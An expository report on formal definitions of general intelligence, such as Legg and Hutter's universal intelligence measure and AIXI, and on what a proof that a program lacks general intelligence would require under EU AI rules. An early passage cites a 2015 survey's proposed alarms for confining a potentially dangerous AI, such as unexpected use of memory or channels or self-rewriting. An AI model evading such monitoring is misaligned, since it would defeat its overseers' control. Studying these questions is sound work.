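# Formal definitions of general intelligence and what it would take to certify that a system lacks it

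## What a certificate of non-generality would have to show

In artificial intelligence research, general intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Several researchers have tried to define it mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score a system by the reward it would collect across all environments that a computer could simulate. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Other proposals use test batteries from human psychology or a list of tasks. These definitions are mostly meant for recognising general intelligence. A non-generality certificate is a proof, or evidence with a stated error rate, that a particular program lacks it. The verifier is the person or program that has to produce the certificate, and the target property is the mathematically stated property that the verifier tries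 to rule out.

Suppose a company uses more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a neural network to transcribe speech, and tells a regulator that the network does nothing else. This example comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. By the Commission's rule of thumb, a model trained with that much computation that produces text counts as general-purpose, but the guidelines exempt the transcriber if it "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". The word "only" makes this hard to prove. A thousand test recordings can show that the network transcribes well, but not whether it would also answer questions or write code if given a different kind of input.

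An early reason to settle what such a certificate must show appears in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, circulated in 2015. Its section on confining a potentially dangerous AI lists possible triggers for an automatic alarm: unexpected use of memory or communication channels, a program rewriting itself beyond certain limits, or a change in some "high-level ability metric". The survey then asks whether better measures of general intelligence, extending work by Legg and others, could help with alarms of the last kind. An alarm is easier to build than a certificate because it needs only a lower bound on ability, since someone can shut the system down once it has demonstrably reached a given level. A certificate needs an upper bound, and an alarm that has not sounded provides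 one only if the verifier knows it would have sounded had the system reached that level.

More recent proposals would permit only bounded systems. Aguirre (2023), in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, last revised in March 2025, argues against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The essay's website proposes holding back systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and building "Tool AI" instead. Such a rule works only if somebody can tell whether a given program is prohibited. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, concedes that telling benign from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of verifying compliance.

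European law comes nearest to requiring a showing of this kind, but it provides only for an argument. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may argue that the model lacks capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that centres on halting dangerous advances in capability while leaving people access to current, safe applications.

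### Agents, environments and programs

Many of the formal definitions model an agent interacting with an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π is a rule that maps the history to the next action. An environment μ is a rule that maps the history and the latest action to the next observation and reward, possibly with some randomness. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward when π interacts with μ, with rewards scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1.

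For the transcriber, an observation is a clip of audio, an action is a line of text, and the reward is the share of words transcribed correctly. Chess, with the moves suitably encoded, is another environment, and the transcriber's policy has a value there too, presumably close to zero. Asking what else the transcriber can do means asking about the value V(π, μ) of its policy π in every environment μ that the developer did not mention.

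That leaves open which environments count, and how much. Several definitions weight them by simplicity, measured by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows by a simple counting argument that more than three quarters of the strings of any given length have no program more than two bits shorter than the string itself. A computable environment is itself a program, so it also has a complexity.

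Program length depends on the language, which theorists fix by choosing a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If U and V are two reference machines of the usual, efficient kind, there is a constant b such that K_U(x) and K_V(x), the lengths of the shortest programs that output x on each machine, differ by at most b for every string x. This is because a program for V also runs on U with a fixed-length interpreter in front of it. Bédard calls the constant irrelevant for strings that are long enough, but definitions that favour simple environments give most weight to short strings, to which this does not apply.

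No program computes K. Suppose a program M did. For any number B, someone could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to find the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds B. That program has to contain M, a few fixed instructions and the number B, which takes about 2 log B bits to write down. For large B, the whole program is shorter than B bits, yet it prints a string that no program of B bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

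Uncomputability comes in degrees, and the degree matters a good deal to a verifier. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a given number is prime, is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. A question is semi-decidable if some program halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a given program ever halts. Running the program will eventually show that it halts if it does, but if it doesn't, in Bédard's words, "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting".

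A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. One example is the probability that a reference machine halts when coin flips supply its program. You can estimate it by running more programs for more steps each round, and adding 2^−n to a running sum whenever a program of length n halts. The sum rises towards the right value, but no one ever knows how much the programs still running will add. This procedure will eventually confirm that the number exceeds a threshold, if it does, but it can never confirm that the number lies below one. To certify that a system lacks general intelligence, a verifier would have to show that it falls below the threshold.

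### How the form of a definition fixes the certificate

What a verifier must prove depends first on the logical form of the target property, and only then on the details of intelligence. The arguments in this section are derived here, not taken from a source, and are short enough to check by hand.

Let "general" mean success at every task, so that V(π, μ) is at least some threshold θ for every environment μ in a class E. Then proving that V(π, μ) is below θ for one environment in E is enough to show that a system is not general. If the program and environment are both deterministic and the test is finite, a single run can prove failure, as when a transcription program loses a game of chess. If chance plays a part, repeated runs give evidence with a stated error rate.

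This certificate is easy to produce because the definition is too strict. Let E contain every computable environment. For any deterministic computable policy π, we can build an environment that runs a copy of π and, at each step, rewards the agent only if its action differs from π's. This environment is computable because π is, so it belongs to E. An agent that always acts differently from π gets the maximum reward there, while π gets zero. So no deterministic computable policy is general in this sense, however capable it is, and the verifier could issue a certificate for every one of them.

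An average is more forgiving. Give each environment a weight w(μ), let the weights add up to 1, and call π general if the weighted average of V(π, μ) is at least θ. A single failure now proves very little, and the verifier needs an upper bound on the whole average. Suppose the verifier has measured the system exactly on environments that carry a share W of the total weight, and that these contribute S to the average. The rest can contribute anything from nothing to 1 − W, since no value exceeds 1. The true average therefore lies between S and S + (1 − W), and the certificate requires

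S + (1 − W) < θ.

If θ is 0.5 and the system averages 0.2 on tested environments that carry 70 per cent of the weight, then S is 0.14. The verifier has to count every untested environment as a possible success, which makes the upper bound 0.44. This is below θ, so the certificate holds. If the tested environments carry only half the weight, the same average gives an upper bound of 0.60, and the certificate fails. Someone who wants to show that the system *is* general can ignore the untested environments and needs only S to reach θ.

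Random sampling reduces this problem if the verifier can draw environments according to their weights. If 1,000 independent draws give an average score of 0.40, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, puts the true average below about 0.45 with 99 per cent confidence, which provides a certificate with a stated error rate. Making these draws is easy for a finite list of tasks but very hard when the weights come from K.

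Under other definitions, an agent is general if it eventually learns to do well, however slowly. Suppose the score is the long-run average reward, and we have a record of the system's first n steps. If the system receives full reward on every later step, its long-run average is 1, because the first n steps make up a vanishing share of the total. If it receives zero reward on every later step, the average is 0. Both outcomes are consistent with the same record, so no finite record can show whether the system is general. A learner that needs a billion examples before it improves looks, until then, just like a program that cannot learn. Reading the code can sometimes show that a system will never improve, for example because it ignores its input, but by Rice's theorem no single procedure can settle such questions for every program.

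### Four tests for a definition

A definition can be exact and still be useless to a verifier. Four questions bring out most of the ways in which that happens.

1. The absence test: when a system lacks the property, can a verifier establish that it does, by proof or with a stated error rate, at a cost someone could pay?
2. The stability test: does the verdict stay the same when someone changes a choice that had no strong reason behind it, such as the reference machine, the weights or the threshold?
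3. The danger test: does the definition refuse a certificate to the systems that people worry about?
4. The specialist test: does it grant one to harmless specialists?

The 2015 survey distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). The absence test concerns verification, while the danger and specialist tests concern validity. Proof can't make up for a failure of validity, because even a flawless proof that a system lacks a property protects nobody if it is the wrong property.

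The European rules give a small example of an unstable threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines presumed a model to be general-purpose from 10^22 operations, and the final version raised the threshold to 10^23. A model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations would therefore be presumed general-purpose under the draft but not under the final text, even though the model had not changed. The Commission has some discretion because it treats the figure as indicative only, but a formal certificate would not allow that discretion.

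*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as exclusions, and these make a reasonable starting set for the specialist test. The natural candidates for the danger test are the systems Aguirre would hold back. A narrow program can also be dangerous. One that is good only at designing toxins, for instance, could correctly be certified as non-general, but the certificate would not show that it is safe.

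The tests conflict. Defining generality as "succeeds in every computable environment" easily passes the absence test but completely fails the danger test, as the contrary environment showed. Under the definition "competent at two or more distinct tasks", no dangerous generalist would receive a certificate, but neither would a transcriber that can translate.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, built a comparable instrument for the reverse claim, that AGI has already arrived. It scores families of definitions on five criteria and audits who wrote each definition, who gains from it and who may revise it. It was tested on the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was certified only under the performance-based definition. It was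 not certified under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and it stayed undecided under the economic one for lack of evidence that machines had replaced labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves little weight, but the result still illustrates how far a verdict can depend on the definition. A failure to certify AGI's arrival also does not certify its absence, since the question may be undecided.

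### What the certificate is about

"The program" in the transcription case could mean any of three things, and a certificate for one does not apply to the others.

"The system" could mean the trained policy, the network with its weights frozen. This is the most tractable object because it is a fixed rule from histories to actions. But the policy responds to the whole history, so a frozen network may still learn a new task from instructions and examples in its input. A certificate has to cover anything it could learn this way.

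The system being certified could mean the learning algorithm, the procedure that turned recordings into a transcriber. Given other data, the same procedure might produce a chatbot. A certificate for the algorithm would have to state that no data set within some range, and no amount of training within some budget, yields a general policy. This claim is far stronger than one about the transcriber alone, and it is probably false for widely used training methods. The theory that might support it is also limited. According to the 2015 survey, the guarantees of statistical learning theory hold mostly in somewhat unrealistic settings, and even there they need prohibitively large samples.

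"System" could also mean the deployed system, which is the policy together with its harness: the prompts, memory, tools and retries that surround it in use. If the transcriber's output is fed to a second model that answers questions, the combination may be general even though the transcriber is as narrow as before. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems and attaches generality to the model, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Under a Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A mathematical certificate is easier to invalidate, since even a small change to the weights gives a different policy.

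The proof required also depends on whether the certificate covers a bare model or a deployed system. To certify a bare model for general release, a verifier has to show that no harness a user might plausibly build would make it generally intelligent, and the set of such harnesses is large and ill-defined. Certifying a deployed system requires examining only one harness, but the certificate lapses when somebody adds a tool.

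## Universal intelligence as an average over all computable environments

The best-known mathematical definition of general intelligence scores a policy by its weighted average performance over every environment that a computer can simulate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) derived it from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. They looked for common features in definitions by Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and others, such as Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". In nearly all of them, an individual interacts with its surroundings and succeeds or fails at some goal. Many also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

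The formula had already appeared in 2006 in a shorter paper of theirs, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. The 2007 article tied it more closely to the psychological literature.

### From a sentence to a formula

A tester can't simply tell an arbitrary machine what its goals are, because that would assume it understands language. Animal researchers get around the same problem with food, and Legg and Hutter use reward in the same way. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess, even though nobody told it the rules.

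When the reward arrives also matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps the second is ahead, with 936 against 900. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, is to shrink rewards by a constant factor for every step of delay. But the factor determines how far ahead an agent needs to look (about 20 steps for a factor of 0.95), and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a setting. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then

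V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step. How much early success is worth now depends on each environment's own schedule of rewards.

This condition sometimes helps a verifier, by an argument derived here. If the reward at step k is at most 2^−k, the rewards after step n add up to at most 2^−n, so the first twenty steps determine a run's total reward to within about a millionth. By contrast, no finite record can determine a long-run average. The argument works only if the verifier knows the limit on each step's reward. An environment that gives its whole reward at step one billion also satisfies the condition, but its first twenty steps are uninformative.

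Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as a set E, which contains every environment that has bounded total reward and probabilities a program can compute. E includes coin tossing, since a program can compute the odds even if it can't predict the tosses. They leave out uncomputable environments because no computer could run a test in them, and they think little is lost, since standard physics contains no law known to be uncomputable.

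There are infinitely many environments in E, so they cannot all carry the same positive weight. The formula makes the weight fall with complexity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the universal intelligence of the policy π. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's value in that environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the average.

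No valid program may be the beginning of another. Without this condition, there could be 2^n programs of length n, each with weight 2^−n, so every length could contribute 1 to the total weight and the sum would be infinite. With it, the total weight is at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. Because the total can be less than 1, Υ is strictly a weighted sum rather than an average, but dividing by the total weight would change every score by the same factor.

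An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that has an intricate structure but is easy, because the reward is always maximal whatever the agent does. A simple environment can also be hard. For example, a few lines of code can generate two huge primes by a fixed rule, show the agent their product and reward it only for finding the factors. One consequence, derived here, is that no agent scores zero, because environments that always give the maximum reward add the same amount to every agent's score. Any threshold for general intelligence has to be higher than that amount.

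### How the formula ranks agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by comparing a series of agents, starting with one that acts at random. This agent earns some reward in environments where rewards don't depend on its actions, but it exploits no regularities, so its score is low.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. If the shortest program for chess were 200 bits long, for example, perfect play would add less than 10^−60 to the score. Legg and Hutter regard this as the right result, because Deep Blue would be useless if the rules changed, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

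The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. It takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. It beats the random agent because almost every environment has some regularity it can use. It also beats Deep Blue, which would miss even trivial regularities outside chess.

Two small games show what this learner lacks. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 2^−k at step k whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the simple learner does not relate its action to the one before. A version whose table covers the last two steps does, and it scores higher. In the second game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding yields more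 than five times the reward of resting for the same two steps. A learner that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom unless it climbs by chance, while one that plans two steps ahead climbs. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, is at the top of the scale.

These comparisons are plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for them by inspection, without computing any agent's score. They do not compare Deep Blue directly with the random agent, and it isn't obvious which would score higher. In the alternating game with two actions, the random agent earns half the reward on average, while a program that always repeats one action earns nothing. They also concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

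### A low score as grounds for a certificate

The definition sets no threshold for general intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a graded measure to a yes-or-no definition because any threshold would be arbitrary. But a verifier needs a threshold to certify that a system lacks general intelligence. If general intelligence means a score of at least θ, the certificate has to establish that Υ(π) < θ.

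Υ is not computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The following small example, worked out for this report, assumes that the verifier knows every score exactly and shows how useful a certificate would then be.

Take just three environments, with complexities of 5, 10 and 20 bits. Their weights are 1/32, 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that earns half the reward everywhere scores

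½ × (1/32 + 1/1,024 + 1/1,048,576) ≈ 0.016.

Almost all of this comes from the 5-bit environment. A system that performs perfectly in the 20-bit environment and earns nothing in the other two scores about 0.000001, nearly 17,000 times less. A threshold of 0.01 gives the following verdicts.

| Agent | Score | Certificate of non-generality? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the reward in all three environments | 0.016 | No |
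| Full reward in the 20-bit environment only | 0.000001 | Yes |
| Full reward in the 10-bit and 20-bit environments | 0.00098 | Yes |
| Full reward in the 5-bit environment only | 0.031 | No |

The specialist in the last row is refused a certificate although it can do only the simplest task, while an agent that masters both of the harder-to-describe environments receives one. Lowering the threshold does not fix this. To refuse a certificate to the master of the 20-bit environment, θ would have to be no higher than 1/1,048,576. Any agent that earned at least 1/32,768 of the reward in the 5-bit environment would then be refused too, and a random agent could easily earn that much.

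Mastering one complex environment therefore hardly changes the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) objects that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Because the total weight is finite, there is always a length beyond which all environments together hardly count, but it depends on the reference machine and need not be 100 bits. Each long program has little weight, but there can be very many of them. The example contains one 20-bit environment, while the full sum might contain thousands. A general learner earns reward in many of them at once, whereas a specialist earns it only in its own.

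Our own world is presumably far more complex than 20 bits. Its laws may have a short description, but an environment also has to specify which signals reach the agent and what earns reward, perhaps down to the layout of an office or the wishes of its customers. Counting all the world's many tasks together adds little weight, as a short calculation shows (again derived here). Suppose the shortest program for each task consists of a C-bit description of the world followed by a description of the task. If no task description is the beginning of another, the second parts have weights that add up to at most 1, so all the tasks together weigh at most 2^−C. With C equal to 100, performing every task perfectly would add less than 10^−30 to a system's score. If the system did badly in simple environments, it could therefore score below even a very low threshold and be certified as lacking general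 intelligence.

A defender of the definition would object to that proviso. Simple environments test learning itself, since an agent that starts without the answer has to find a regularity and exploit it. The ability that lets a system learn to act in a complicated world should also let it learn to alternate between two actions. On this view, giving complex environments little weight does no harm, because a general learner that does well in them will also do well in simple ones.

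A proof by Alexander lends this some support. In his deterministic setting, for any agent and any single environment, another agent can earn the same total reward while ignoring everything it receives, by replaying the first agent's actions from a list. Success in one environment, however complex, therefore does not demonstrate learning. This is less reassuring for a verifier concerned about harm, because a replayed action has the same effects as a chosen one.

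The defence fails for systems that begin with much built-in knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) points out that agents that start with substantial knowledge of conditions on Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, even though AIXI has the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's reference machine. Hibbard would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would drive better, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

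A hypothetical program could have extensive built-in knowledge of chemistry, software and human behaviour but no ability to learn from reward. It might do no better than chance in the two small games, so it could be certified as lacking general intelligence despite being very capable in the world it was built for. Legg and Hutter argue that a very high score implies good performance in most simple environments and many complex ones. A certificate relies on the converse, that a system with broad abilities in our world must have a high score, and their argument doesn't establish that. How closely a given trained network resembles this program is an empirical question. Training leaves much of the network's knowledge fixed in its weights, but the network may also adapt to what appears in its input.

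The same problem may arise with people. Much of the human brain processes input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person's universal intelligence is so high compared with that of some machine learning algorithms. They say that only experiments could tell. If it isn't, a threshold low enough to deny a human a certificate would also deny one to those algorithms, including harmless ones.

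Speed creates a smaller mismatch. Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. The environment in their framework waits for each action, so a program that needs a century per move would score as well as one that makes the same moves immediately. The verifier would have to refuse a certificate to both.

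### Whether simple environments should weigh most

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They illustrate it with an intelligence test question that asks what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, and its next value is 58. Test designers count 10 as correct because they expect people to choose the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter argue that if using Occam's razor is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward it on average, and giving simple environments more weight has that effect.

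It can only do so on average, as one of their examples shows. A questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?". Each "yes" wins the note, so after a dozen rounds an intelligent player will keep saying yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck. A measure that weighted this game as heavily as the simpler version without the gun would give the lucky player too much credit.

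The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor, though they welcome the attempt to measure intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and they object that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret in very different ways. They add that arguments for simplicity in machine learning arose from practical concerns about computation and predicting new data, and do not assume that the truth is simple. They also note that the world contains both simple and complex things, from elementary particles to galaxies and from individual people to nations.

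Part of this criticism does not apply to the formula. Legg and Hutter define simplicity exactly, as program length, although that makes the result depend on the reference machine. The sum also includes every environment in E, so no one has to bet on the single simplest hypothesis.

Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable when infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, by an argument derived here. Only finitely many environments can weigh more than a given amount, say one in a million, so any environment more complex than all of these weighs at most one in a million. The same holds for any smaller amount, so the weights must shrink toward zero as complexity grows.

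This argument does not answer the objection about evidence. It does not require the weight to halve with each bit, and it allows a verifier to give a 300-bit environment more weight than a 5-bit one. Legg and Hutter have a reason to think that simple environments test inference well, but that is not evidence that a system will be used in simple environments. A verifier who wants to know what a system could do in our world needs weights that reflect that world.

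*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the universal weighting for giving the most weight to the easiest problems (strictly, the simplest), and considers equal weights over a finite set of problems instead. In the three-environment example, equal weights raise the specialist's score to 0.33, against 0.5 for the agent that earns half the reward everywhere. This shrinks the gap from a factor of nearly 17,000 to one of 1.5, but somebody has to choose the set. Weighting all possible problems equally would not work, because David Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem states, roughly, that all learners perform equally well on such an average. The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because its weights are unequal.

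*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) makes a task's weight depend on its difficulty, measured by the complexity of an acceptable policy for the task. A complex environment that rewards every agent therefore counts as easy, because a trivial policy suffices.

Instead of using numerical weights, Alexander lets environments "vote" on which of two agents is more intelligent. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and the votes are counted with an ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic. If no single environment can dictate the result and each is listed only once as a voter, then no finite set of environments can affect the result. This is the reverse of the bias towards simple environments, and it is worse for a verifier because every test covers only finitely many environments. Alexander calls his method purely theoretical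 and useless for concrete computations.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Υ as one member of a family of measures in which environments may have any non-negative weights. That is too much freedom for certification, by an argument original to this report. The contrary environment, which rewards an agent only for departing from a given deterministic computable policy, belongs to E if its rewards shrink suitably. If the weights sum to 1 and this environment has 99 per cent of the total, the policy scores at most 0.01. A verifier who may choose the weights after seeing the program can therefore certify that any such program lacks general intelligence, however capable it is. To prevent this, the verifier must fix the weights in advance and justify them independently of the program.

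## AIXI and the notions of optimal behaviour

Any threshold on the universal intelligence score is arbitrary, so a verifier might prefer to compare a program with the best possible agent. On Legg and Hutter's scale that agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. A certificate would then show that the program falls short of optimal behaviour in AIXI's sense. But researchers have defined "optimal" in several ways, and these definitions lead to very different certificates.

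### How AIXI chooses an action

Before it has seen anything, AIXI gives each environment ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), as in the universal intelligence formula. After every step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that made the history likely gain weight and those that contradict it are eliminated. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan over the remaining environments, where a plan includes a response to anything the agent might observe. It takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the process at the next step.

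Many versions of AIXI discount future rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by a factor γₜ. These factors have a finite sum, and Γₜ is their sum from step t onwards. Dividing the discounted total by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1.

A toy version, made up for this report, shows how these parts fit together. Suppose there are only two possible environments, and the agent has two buttons. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B pays nothing in the stingy environment, which takes 4 bits to describe, and 1 in the generous environment, which takes 6 bits. The prior weights are 1/16 and 1/64, which amount to probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Pressing A forever has a value of 0.5. Pressing B once would reveal which environment is real, and the agent could then stay with B or go back to A. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, trying B is worth

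0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5γ = 0.2 + 0.4γ.

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.56, so the agent tries B. With γ = 0.5 it is only 0.4, so the agent presses A, learns nothing and faces the same choice at the next step. So it never tries B, even if B would give twice the reward.

Hutter writes the full definition in one line, here for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discounting:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

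The last sum runs over every program q that outputs the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. This sum contains both the prior and the update, because a program that contradicts the history contributes nothing. The alternating maximums and sums represent planning, in which AIXI picks the best action at each future step and averages over what the environment might send back.

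### Matching AIXI's score, exactly or nearly

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) tabulates six notions of optimality. One is optimality in a single environment that the designer knows in advance. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is optimal in this sense. Proving that a system lacks this kind of optimality reveals little about its generality, since a person who sometimes loses at noughts and crosses lacks it too.

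Balanced Pareto optimality means having the highest possible universal intelligence score. AIXI has it by construction, provided the score uses the same discounting and reference machine as AIXI. No program has it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine, by constructing an adversarial environment for any program that matched it. A verifier could therefore certify every program as non-optimal without examining it, so the certificate would carry no information.

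The one exception is an agent with a single fixed lifetime. It has only finitely many different policies, so an optimal one can be written as a finite table, which a program could contain. But no program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

A verifier might ask instead whether a program comes close to AIXI's score. Some programs do, because of discounting. Suppose two policies choose the same actions for the first k steps. In any environment, they collect the same expected reward during those steps. After that their values can differ by at most 1, and the remaining steps carry only a share Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ of the total weight. It follows that

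|V(π₁, ν) − V(π₂, ν)| ≤ Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁

for every environment ν. The same bound holds for the weighted average over environments, which is the universal intelligence score.

The share on the right tends to zero as k grows. A program can therefore use a lookup table that lists AIXI's action after every history of up to k steps, then repeat one fixed action once the table runs out, and its score will get arbitrarily close to AIXI's as k grows. Leike and Hutter use this argument to prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy.

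The size of the table depends on the discounting. Take an agent that can receive only two different inputs at each step (figures calculated for this report). If each step counts half as much as the one before, the steps after the seventh carry 1/128 of the total weight, so a table with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 entries comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If each step counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, the table must cover 459 steps for the same accuracy and needs about 10^138 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

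A verifier testing for near-optimality could not certify that the 127-entry table lacks it, even though the table is only a short list of canned responses. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right entries, but a program that contained them would be near-optimal.

Requiring near-optimality after every possible history, and not just at the start, rules out this kind of table, but it can also rule out every program. In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment where, at a certain signal, the agent must choose between a reward of 0.5 at every later step and a gamble. The gamble gives a reward of 1 at every later step if a particular program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. An agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to gamble exactly when the program halts, so its choices would solve the halting problem,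 which no program can do. This construction is for agents with a finite lifetime, and a similar one based on an even harder problem covers discounted rewards. On such a machine every program lacks the property, so certifying that a system lacks it again doesn't distinguish that system from any other program.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

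1. Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one.
2. Because their values differ somewhere, there must be a history h that both policies can reach and after which they choose different actions. Call the step at which they part k. Some reward that counts must still be to come at that point, or the difference could not affect their values.
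3. Define an environment μ that sends the observations and rewards in h for the first k − 1 steps, whatever the agent does. At step k it checks the action. If this is the action that π takes after h, μ pays 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise it pays 0 at every step from then on.
4. In μ, the two policies receive the same inputs and act identically until step k, so they have earned the same amount. From then on π earns the maximum and σ earns nothing, so π does better than σ in μ.
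5. A program for μ needs to contain only one finite history and one action, so μ is computable even if π is not. It therefore belongs to the class, which contradicts the assumption that σ does at least as well as π everywhere.

By this argument every policy is Pareto optimal, including AIXI and a program that always presses the same button, so a verifier can never certify that a system lacks the property. Restricting the class of environments may not help. Since μ needs only finitely many internal states, every policy is still Pareto optimal in the class of finite-state environments.

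Pareto optimality does distinguish between systems on a short list of tasks, but badly. In an example made up for this report, one assistant scores 90 per cent on each of ten tasks and another scores 91 per cent on each. A speech transcriber scores 95 per cent on transcription and zero on the other nine. If these are the only systems compared, the assistant with 90 per cent is not Pareto optimal, so it receives a certificate of non-generality although it does well on all ten tasks. The transcriber does not receive one, because neither assistant transcribes as well.

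### Optimal behaviour in the long run

Other notions concern what an agent eventually learns. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) measures an agent's shortfall at each step, the gap between the value of its policy from that point on and the best value any policy could achieve from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

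A stricter notion, the self-optimising property, requires the shortfall to vanish along every possible history, including ones the agent's own actions would never produce. No policy achieves this across all computable environments, so showing that a program lacks it is pointless.

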